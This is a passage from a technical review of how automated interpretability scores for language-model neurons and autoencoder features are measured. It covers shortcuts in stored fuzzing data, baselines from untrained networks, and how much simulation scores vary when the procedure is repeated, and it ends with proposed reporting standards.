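| Jev | explanation and text | 0.197 |
| GPT-4's simulator | explanation and text | 0.160 |
| Jev, shuffled explanations | another neuron's explanation, and text | 0.017 |

The first-five rule beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. A crude rule can do this because many neurons fire on several tokens in each of their top texts. Firing on 6 of the 64 tokens in each top text is enough for a score of about 0.22, according to the earlier formula for η.

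Chen chose this rule after looking at the data, which makes its score somewhat optimistic. GPT-4 also couldn't have used the rule, because it had no access to the order of the texts. The comparison therefore doesn't show that GPT-4's explanations are useless. They contain information that the rule lacks. GPT-4's predictions had an average within-text correlation of 0.143 with the true activations, while the rule treats all tokens in a text the same.

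The last row of the table supports the explanations more directly. When Chen gave Jev the same texts with explanations taken from other neurons, Jev's score fell almost to zero, so nearly all of its 0.197 depends on having the right explanation for the neuron.

A shuffled explanation is an easy control to beat, though. For a neuron that fires only on "don't stop", the explanation "the word 'stop'" would score far higher than a shuffled one. Beating the control can show that an explanation is related to its neuron, but the explanation could still be much too broad.

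The first-five rule also confirms that a score of this size is possible without any knowledge of which tokens activate the neuron. Chen proposes that researchers report the best explanation-free rule next to every score, and count a score as evidence about the explanation only if it beats that rule and falls to the rule's level or lower after shuffling.

This standard seems too strict for OpenAI's data, where the simulator had no access to the order. It makes more sense for tests in which the scoring model's input includes the pattern that reveals the answer.

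### A shortcut in stored fuzzing data

Fuzzing is such a test, because the scoring model reads the marks. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. Each run has 20 activating texts and five non-activating ones. The feature's strongest activation was on the ninth token in 91.3% of the activating texts, because the program that made them cut a window of 17 tokens around that activation.

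The program then marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the peak, so it almost always marks the ninth token. In non-activating texts it picks tokens at random, but it resets the random number generator to the same seed each time. It therefore keeps picking the same positions, which almost never include the ninth.

A rule that answers "yes" whenever the centre token has a mark reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models that did the original scoring averaged 0.838.

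The number of marks also reveals which texts are activating. In each non-activating text, the program marks as many tokens as are active in the average activating text, rounded up. But it doesn't mark weakly active tokens in the activating texts, so those have fewer marks (an average of 1.9, compared with 3.6 in non-activating texts). The test description in Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* mentions random marks "with the same proportion" as in activating texts, which doesn't match these counts. It also gives the sample as 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts, but the stored runs have 25.

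| Subject model | Centre rule | Mark-count rule | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 500 features | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 features | 0.552 | 0.981 | 0.794 |

The centre rule fails on the Gemma features because the peak can be anywhere in their 127-token windows. Counting the marks still works because non-activating texts have about twice as many as activating texts.

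Neuronpedia didn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code and inferred which version had produced the runs. If the program had instead placed the marks in non-activating texts at truly random positions, the centre rule would score 0.880, still above the language models' average, but it would win on only 523 of the 1,001 runs. The count rule is safer because it doesn't depend on where the marks are.

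EleutherAI's current software has a similar problem. It always marks the same position in non-activating texts, and a rule that checks this position reaches 0.978. Chen also found that the software draws ten of each feature's 50 test texts from those already given to the explainer. This could raise scores for explanations that merely list the words in those texts.

A simple formula gives the most that any rule based on marks can achieve. Let P₊ be the distribution of the marks in activating texts and P₋ their distribution in non-activating texts. The total variation distance TV between the two is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event. Then

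balanced accuracy ≤ ½(1 + TV).

Suppose that 80% of activating texts and 10% of non-activating texts have fewer than three marks. A rule that answers "yes" when a text has fewer than three marks is right for 80% of activating texts and 90% of non-activating texts, so its balanced accuracy is 0.85. If the marks don't differ between the two groups in any other way, the total variation distance (TV) between their distributions is 0.7, and no rule based only on the marks can do better. When the two distributions are the same, every such rule scores 0.5.

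To remedy this, the program could mark each non-activating text at the same positions as a randomly chosen activating text of the same length. Chen worked out this design but didn't build or test it.

### Whether scoring models take the shortcut

A shortcut does no harm if the scoring models ignore it. The most informative cases are texts where the centre rule gives the wrong answer, but there are very few. In a smaller set of 50 features with three scoring models, each model judged 11 activating texts without a centre mark and five non-activating texts with one. The models correctly accepted 9, 9 and 10 of the activating texts, and all three rejected all five non-activating texts.

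So the models mostly gave the right answer when the centre rule didn't. It is less clear whether they relied on the number of marks. They were more accurate on features for which the count rule was more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.3, but features that fire on only one or two tokens may simply be easier to judge.

Training a model on such data is riskier, since the model can learn any pattern that improves its predictions. Chen trained a small model (23 million parameters) on stored windows from 360 features to predict which tokens activate a feature. On windows from 100 other features, it scored 0.526 when trained with explanations and 0.438, or 83% as much, when trained without them. The version trained with explanations fell to 0.193 on windows without the centre cue.

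Some of that 0.438 may come from learned patterns in which words commonly activate features, because this model still received the text. Either way, the explanations contributed little. Training a second copy without explanations would be a useful check on any fine-tuned simulator, including Transluce's.

### Texts cut at random

The centred windows are an even bigger problem for simulation than for fuzzing. A rule that ignores both the explanation and the text, predicting 1 for the centre token and 0 for all others, scores 0.720 on the stored windows of 49 features. On the same windows, Jev scores 0.478, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using OpenAI's all-at-once method, scores 0.386.

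Chen first tried to remove the cue by joining four windows into one longer text, but this created four predictable peaks. A rule based on the centres of the four windows scored 0.496, and Jev scored 0.476.

Cutting new windows from ordinary web text worked better. For each feature, Chen took five windows of 64 tokens around activating tokens, with the peak at a random distance from the start, and five random windows. The average scores were:

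| Predictor | Average score |
|---|---|
| Jev, true explanation | 0.331 |
| Jev, shuffled explanation | 0.013 |
| Llama, true explanation | 0.194 |
| Llama, shuffled explanation | 0.019 |
| Best position shared by all features | 0.015 |
| Best position for each feature separately | 0.171 |
| Each text's true average activation | 0.166 |

This is good evidence for the method. Both simulators did much better with the true explanation than with a shuffled one (on 46 of the 49 features for Jev and 41 for Llama), and no position shared by all features predicted much. Jev also scored clearly higher than the controls in the last two rows, which use the true activations.

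Llama's score was not clearly better than the score of the best position for each feature. But that is a demanding comparison, because the best of 64 positions is chosen for each feature after the fact. With only ten windows per feature, some position will usually do fairly well by luck.

### Levels and rankings

Jev's average fell from 0.478 on the stored windows to 0.331 on the new ones, and scores fell for 44 of the 49 features. The centre cue may not account for the whole difference, since the new windows are also longer and half of them are random, compared with a fifth of the stored ones. But the same scorer with the same explanations gave quite different averages on the two sets, so averages from studies that cut their texts differently aren't comparable.

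Many researchers care more about which features have better explanations than about how high the scores are. If the cue distorted that ranking, the stored scores should correlate more strongly with the centre rule's scores than with the scores on clean windows. Chen set this criterion before the analysis. The stored scores had a rank correlation of 0.512 with the centre rule's scores and 0.732 with the clean-window scores, so the test didn't show that the cue reorders the features.

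This result doesn't rule out a smaller effect. When Chen tried the test on artificial rankings that mixed the centre rule's scores with the clean ones, it detected a problem only once the centre rule made up about 60% of the mixture. The real test also used only one scorer and the features of one autoencoder.

### The precedent of saliency maps

Researchers studying image classifiers had faced a similar problem earlier. A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that supposedly drive a model's output, such as the outline of a bird in a photograph. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after.

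Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, barely changed when random weights replaced everything the network had learned. The maps looked convincing largely because they traced edges in the image, which an ordinary edge detector can do without a network. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. A map that stays the same when the weights are randomized can't be used to find problems with the learned weights.

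### Features of untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on five versions of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The versions differ in their weights or in their embeddings, the vectors with which a model starts processing each token:

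| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | learned | learned |
| Initial | Pythia's own, before training | Pythia's own, before training |
| Randomized | random, with the same mean and variance as the learned ones | random in the same way |
| Randomized except embeddings | random in the same way | learned |
| Control | learned | new random vector each time a token occurs |

For each autoencoder, Llama-3.1-70B wrote explanations of 100 features and judged them. Heap and colleagues mainly used fuzzing, because simulation takes a lot of compute and the two tests tend to agree. They report the probability that a correctly marked text gets a higher rating than an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

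In the largest model, the scores for the trained version and the three versions with random weights overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the small models. This helps reconcile the result with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that explanation scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. In that study, many of the random model's features fired on a single token, and the team could make little sense of most of the others.

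The scores were also insensitive to some large differences between autoencoders. On the billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues tried an autoencoder with only twice as many features as the state vector has numbers, and only four features active at a time. The standard version has 64 times as many features as numbers, with 32 active at a time. The smaller autoencoder reconstructed the model's state much worse, but its explanations scored about as well. Severe undertraining did lower the scores, mostly in later layers.

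The result doesn't hold for every kind of data. Heap and colleagues point out that in earlier work on chess, autoencoders recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Useful chess concepts, such as a fork, may not be rare as words are, which would leave a random network with less ready-made structure to pass on.

### Why random networks have explainable features

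In a random network with fixed embeddings, the word "record" starts from the same vector every time. The random layers change that vector in a similar way each time, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for "record". In the control, every occurrence of "record" starts from a different vector, so the autoencoder can't learn that feature. The comparison suggests that the high scores depend much more on tokens having consistent vectors than on learned weights.

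A little algebra shows why a random layer needn't destroy this structure. Suppose that the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a long list of mostly zero values and the columns of D are the directions they stand for. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

The same sparse list z now goes with a new set of directions, WD, which an autoencoder can look for in the same way. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, and in small experiments Heap and colleagues found signs that these steps can make the data look even sparser. They do not establish how much of the structure comes from the text and how much the random network adds.

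The features of trained and random models do differ in another respect. For each feature, Heap and colleagues measured how its total activation is spread over different tokens in its top texts, using entropy. If p is a token's share of that total, the entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p,

up to a choice of scale. It is zero when a single token accounts for everything and rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. In trained models the entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, but in random models it stayed low.

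One feature in the 20th layer of the largest trained model fires on parts of names such as "Dunham" and "Jolie". Its explanation, about segments of surnames, scored 0.90. The trained model had features like this, which cover many tokens and still have high-scoring explanations. In random models, features that covered more tokens tended to have lower scores. An autoencoder with features for surnames can therefore have the same average score as one with features for single words.

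OpenAI's token lookup table would probably show this difference. It should predict a single-token feature almost perfectly, so an explanation could improve on it only slightly. Explanations of features that depend on context should be able to improve on it more.

### True explanations of simple structure

Heap and colleagues suggest a reply to their own result, which is that a random network performs a basic computation, since it preserves the sparse structure of its input, and an autoencoder may describe that computation faithfully. For example, one feature in a random network fires on the token "record" with almost zero entropy, and its explanation, which is about that token, scored 0.969. The explanation is essentially right, so a low score would be a mistake.

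The comparison with saliency maps fails here. A saliency map is supposed to explain a network's decision, so it should change when the network can no longer make that decision. An explanation of a feature only has to describe when the feature fires, so its score can be valid in a random network without measuring what training has achieved.

The reply works for individual explanations, but it doesn't justify the common practice of citing high average scores as evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts a model learned. Heap and colleagues show that a high average can come from features that exist before any learning, so this use of the score requires comparison with an untrained network. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in untrained ones.

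Some explanations of features in random networks score highly even though they describe the features wrongly. One feature fires on the token "hand", mostly in the phrase "on the other hand". Its explanation refers to body parts, objects held in the hand and direct human action, which is wrong for most of the examples, yet it scored 0.917 on fuzzing. A scoring model can easily match a marked "hand" to that explanation and reject a randomly marked word, without considering whether the text is about an actual hand. To catch the error, a test would need texts about fingers or holding things that don't activate the feature.

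The control version also provides evidence about the shortcuts in fuzzing data. Heap and colleagues based their scoring on EleutherAI's software, in which Chen later found revealing marks. If the scoring model had relied on such marks, it should have done well on the control's features too, but it did no better than guessing. This evidence is only indirect, because the version of the software they used may not have had the same flaw.

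### Sanity checks for the measures

Oikarinen and colleagues also ran their two tests of the correlation on other measures. One test removes half of a concept's labels, and the other doubles their number. A measure passes if its score drops in more than 90% of cases on both tests. They regard this as a minimum requirement, so a measure that passes may still be poor.

The last column below shows how well each measure ranked correct pairings of neurons and concepts above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect and about 0 is random:

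| Measure | Score falls with missing labels | Score falls with extra labels | Ranking of correct pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.877 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.661 |
| Spearman correlation, uniform sample | 64.1% | 49.2% | 0.085 |
| Spearman correlation, top-and-random | 80.0% | 59.8% | 0.342 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.798 |
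| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.814 |

Spearman correlation does badly because it depends on the ranking of all the inputs, and most inputs neither activate the neuron nor contain the concept. Anthropic used it for sparse features in 2023, but with different sampling and reweighting from both versions in the table.

The result for balanced accuracy matters more today, since detection and fuzzing commonly use it. Take a feature that fires on 10 texts out of 10,000, and an explanation that fits those 10 and 10 others. Half of its predicted activations are false, so its F1 score is only 0.67. But it is wrong about just 10 of the 9,990 silent texts, which gives

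balanced accuracy = ½(1 + 9,980/9,990) ≈ 0.9995.

The explanation loses a twentieth of a percentage point for being twice as broad as it should be.

Switching to F1 wouldn't solve this on a typical detection set. If the set has 100 activating texts and 100 random non-activating ones, there is about a 90% chance that it contains none of the texts on which the explanation fails, in which case both measures give the explanation a perfect score.

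### Functions with a known description

Checking an explainer is easier when the correct explanation is known in advance. OpenAI's 19 neuron puzzles were an early test of this kind. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains over 2,000 artificial functions, including mathematical formulas, operations on strings of letters and functions that imitate neurons.

The imitation neurons respond to concepts such as road transport or Greek mythology. A language model, Vicuna-13B, reads a word and decides whether it is associated with the concept. The function's output is

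s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁),

where p₁ is the probability Vicuna gives to "1" (associated) and p₀ the probability it gives to "0". Words that people had listed for a concept averaged 0.85, and words listed for other concepts averaged 0.08. Some of the functions respond to either of two unrelated concepts, like a polysemantic neuron.

The explainer can run a function on any input but can't look inside it. Even the best system, based on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It usually found the general pattern but missed exceptions, such as the one continent excluded from a function that gives each country's capital. These results are from 2023, and current models would probably do considerably better.

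Schwettmann and colleagues scored the benchmark's string functions in two ways, so the benchmark can also show how lenient a test is. GPT-4 wrote a program that exactly reproduced the function's output for 23% of the functions, while another model using GPT-4's descriptions picked the function's real behaviour out of three options 82% of the time. Random guessing would score 33% on the second test, but most of the gap between the two scores probably comes from descriptions that are specific enough to rule out two unrelated options and too vague to reproduce the function.

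In one example, GPT-4 investigated the function for road transport, which returned 0.98 for both "car" and "bus" but only 0.13 for "train". GPT-4 still described the concept as ground transportation vehicles, which would include trains. A test that offers a choice between a bus, a Greek goddess and a computer chip would not penalise this description.

The benchmark also gives a mixed verdict on explainers that run their own experiments. For the imitation neurons, Schwettmann and colleagues compared three ways of working:

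| What GPT-4 had to work with | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Only inputs it chose itself | 0.56 |
| Ten fixed inputs, two of them related to the concept | 0.89 |
| The fixed inputs, followed by its own experiments | 0.89 |

When GPT-4 chose its own inputs, it tended to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds only to spiders or to *The New York Times*. Experiments did help with functions that map one thing to another, such as countries to capitals. On these, GPT-4 reached 0.74 with the fixed inputs alone, 0.78 with its own inputs and 0.92 with both. Top-activating texts thus seem to be a good starting point for an investigation, as in SAGE, although it is a poor idea to stop there.

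## How much the score changes when the measurement is repeated

A simulation score comes from one set of texts, one explainer and one simulator. If other reasonable choices would have given a very different score, the score is weak evidence about the unit itself. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time, to measure how much these choices matter.

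They took roughly 250 active features from each of two sparse autoencoders, one for Pythia-160M and one for Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model. Gemini Flash, a small Google model, was the simulator throughout and normally also the explainer. The team varied four things:

- **Text collection:** the Pile (a mixed collection on which both autoencoders were trained), C4 (cleaned web pages), Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub.
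- **Random draw:** five sets of ten texts, each drawn from the 100 that activate the feature most.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- **Wording:** the original explanation or one of three rewordings, scored on the same texts.

### Intraclass correlation

They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

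ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features).

If lasting differences between features have a variance of 0.03 and repeated scores of the same feature have a variance of 0.01, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75. By a common convention, values of 0.75 or higher are good and values below 0.5 are poor.

With two scores per feature, a simple estimate is (B − W)/(B + W). B is twice the variance of the features' average scores, and W is half the mean squared difference between a feature's two scores. Here are four invented features with three possible outcomes of a second measurement:

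| Feature | First score | Small changes | Reshuffled | All lower by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| ICC with first score | – | 0.92 | −0.06 | 0.25 |

The reshuffled scores have the same average as the first scores, although the best feature has become the worst. In the last column, the ranking is unchanged, but the ICC is poor because this version counts a shift shared by all features as disagreement.

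The ICC also depends on how much the features' scores differ. If they are all nearly the same, even small measurement errors will produce a low ICC.

### Results for simulation

The table gives the ICCs that van der Ben and colleagues found for simulation. The last two columns show the average number of features that two top-ten lists share, converted from the paper's measure of overlap. Two lists picked at random would share about half a feature on average.

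| What changed | ICC, Pythia | ICC, Apertus | Shared top ten, Pythia | Shared top ten, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.44 | 4 | 3 |
| Wording | 0.86 | 0.93 | 7 | 9 |

Rewording an explanation hardly changes its score, which is reassuring because the score should depend on what the explanation means. The measured consistency may be slightly too high because Gemini Flash both reworded the explanations and simulated from them. When GPT-4o-mini reworded them instead, the ICC on Pythia was 0.80.

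The result for random draws is the most worrying. In all five draws, one Pythia feature received almost the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but its scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18. The differences in score must come mainly from the texts. Comparing explanations therefore can't show whether their scores are stable.

Detection and fuzzing weren't reliable across draws either, with ICCs between 0.07 and 0.35.

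### Steady averages and changing lists

The average simulation score on Pythia was fairly steady across text collections, at 0.71 on the Pile, 0.67 on C4, 0.66 on Wikipedia and 0.57 on code. Yet the ten best-explained features on one collection were almost never the ten best on another. The average can stay steady while the top ten changes because errors in individual scores largely cancel in an average. If the scores of 200 features each have an independent error of about 0.3, their average has an error of only about 0.02. The errors don't cancel in a top-ten list, which favours features whose scores happened to come out too high.

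Variation between repeated measurements matters most for people who use scores to choose features, for example to steer a model or study a circuit. Averages over many features can still be informative when the individual scores are unreliable.

However, the averages were not steady across draws:

| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
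| Apertus | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

Independent random draws for hundreds of features can't plausibly produce swings this large, let alone the same swings on two unrelated models. Something about each draw must have affected nearly all the features in the same way. One possibility is that a fixed random seed picked the same ranks in the same order for every feature, and the simulator tends to rate texts in certain positions higher. The algebra feature largely follows the pattern, with four of its five scores within 0.1 of the average for the same draw.

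The shared shift helps explain why the ICCs are slightly negative. A shift can make an ICC negative even when the rankings are no less consistent than chance, although Van der Ben and colleagues interpret a negative value as a sign that they are less consistent. The scores would be unreliable even without the shift. The published averages, standard deviations and ICCs imply that the ICC would rise only to about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus. The top-ten lists, which a shared shift can't affect, also agree no better than chance.

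The paper's main conclusion is that these choices in the procedure account for more variance than the design of the autoencoder. For simulation, the design accounted for only 2% to 3%, compared with about half for the random draw. These percentages can exaggerate how much the procedure affects a comparison of designs, because the comparison averages over many features and most of the scatter in individual scores cancels. A shared shift doesn't cancel, but it affects both autoencoders equally if they use the same draw. In the table above, the gap between the two models never exceeds 0.07, while the averages move by about 0.6. Comparisons within one study can therefore be reliable even when those between studies aren't.

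### One number per token or one per text

The study describes the simulator as predicting an activation at every token, as in OpenAI's procedure. But the prompt printed in the appendix calls for one number per text, and its sample answer is a list of four numbers for four texts.

The reported number of model calls is consistent with the printed prompt. The draw experiment on Pythia took 5,970 calls for 239 features and five draws, or about five calls per feature per draw: one to write the explanation and one for each of the study's four tests. The call count isn't proof, because a single call could in principle return predictions for every token of every text.

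If the printed prompt is the one the team used, the score is a correlation over perhaps 10 or 20 texts instead of several hundred tokens. If the two sets of numbers are unrelated, such a correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.33 with ten texts and 0.23 with twenty. Within each draw, the features' scores had standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.35, so this noise could account for most of the differences between features. The score also wouldn't measure whether the simulator picks out the right tokens within a text. The near-zero ICCs would then apply to a text-level variant and couldn't be generalized to the original procedure.

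Chen's results suggest that token-level scores can be much more stable. Jev's scores for 49 features of GPT-2 small had split-half correlations of 0.93 and 0.89 on two sets of texts, so scores from different halves of a set ranked the features similarly. The rank correlation between the two sets was still 0.73. Chen kept the explanations fixed, whereas each draw in the other study used a new one, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

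Ten short texts were enough to tell well-explained features from badly explained ones, but often not enough to pick the better of two explanations of the same feature. When Chen scored all 105 explanations that Neuronpedia held for these features, two halves of the same set of texts gave different best explanations for 25% to 31% of the features. Most features had only two explanations, so random guesses would differ about half the time.

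### Error or a real difference

If the aim is to measure a feature, variation across random draws is error, because the score shouldn't depend on which ten of the feature's top 100 texts were drawn. Variation across explainers can reflect real differences in quality, since if GPT-4o-mini writes a better explanation than Gemini Flash, that explanation should score higher. An ICC of 0.57 or 0.44 is a problem for anyone who treats the score as a property of the feature, but not for someone judging a particular explanation.

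Score changes are hardest to interpret when the text collection changes. One Pythia feature had explanations about products and services on the Pile and C4, with scores of 0.81 and 0.74 respectively. On Wikipedia, its explanation was about disclosures and directives, and the score fell to 0.44. The feature may do something harder to describe on encyclopedia articles. Another feature responded to bacteria and diseases in ordinary text and to computer viruses in code, and its scores stayed between 0.69 and 0.88.

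Van der Ben and colleagues argue that such specialisation can't explain the disagreement between the Pile and C4, since both are general web text. This is reasonable, but the Pile also contains code and scientific papers, so the two aren't interchangeable. Repeating the draws within each collection would settle the matter, because any disagreement between collections beyond that within each would reflect the features, and the rest would be error.

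### Prompt layout and simulator

The explainer's prompt can also affect the score. In 2023, Lee and colleagues got these averages on random neurons of GPT-2 XL with the five layouts they compared:

| Layout | Tokens per prompt | Score, GPT-3.5 as explainer | Score, GPT-4 as explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, a number after every token | 2,338 | 0.096 | 0.121 |
| Plain text, then a list of active tokens | 959 | 0.125 | 0.124 |
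| Active tokens in brackets | 886 | 0.113 | 0.124 |
| Brackets and list | 1,032 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| Brackets and list with activations | 1,360 | 0.109 | 0.122 |

Only GPT-3.5 clearly improved with the shorter layouts. Adding the activations to the list didn't clearly help either explainer, which suggests that clutter hurt the weaker one's performance. These models are now old, and a current explainer would probably be even less sensitive to layout.

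Changing the simulator changes the score even when the explanations stay the same. Paulo and colleagues gave three simulators the same explanations of 100 features and found median scores of 0.33 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.29 for Llama 70B and 0.26 for Llama 8B. Claude's simulation scores also agreed better with the fuzzing scores than Llama 70B's did (0.75 against 0.69), so the stronger simulator's scores may be more accurate as well as higher. On the GPT-2 XL neurons that Chen sampled, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 0.125, lower than both GPT-4 and Jev.

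The form of the question can also change the score. Chen asked Jev to rate each token on scales with different numbers of grades. On neurons, ten grades gave a higher average than two (0.197 against 0.179). On autoencoder features, two grades gave the higher average, though that difference may be due to chance. Identifying each token only by its position, instead of also quoting it, had a much larger effect, lowering the average on features from 0.50 to 0.34. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports something similar for a related task, in which a language model predicts a classifier's decisions from explanations. In that study, a revised prompt format significantly raised scores for eight of ten prompt types and lowered them for one.

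By contrast, running the same simulator twice on identical input adds very little error. Jev's repeated predictions were rarely identical, but they correlated at 0.995 or higher.

### What a reported score has to state

Van der Ben and colleagues propose that every study report its text collection, how it selected the activating texts, the number of random draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. They also suggest minimum values of 0.5 for the ICC and twice the chance level for the overlap between top lists. The second threshold is very lenient, because with 240 features, two top-ten lists can pass it while sharing fewer than one feature on average.

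Their list leaves out the simulator, which they held fixed. For a simulation score to be comparable with another, a study also has to state:

- the simulator, its exact prompt and its rating scale
- whether it predicts an activation for each token or each text
- the number and length of the scoring texts, and how many are top texts and how many random
- whether the correlation pools all tokens or averages over texts
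- how many explanations competed for each unit, and whether the final score comes from new texts
- the score of the best explanation-free rule on the same texts.

Publishing the true and predicted activations, as OpenAI did, is even better, because other researchers can then recompute the score in whatever form they need.
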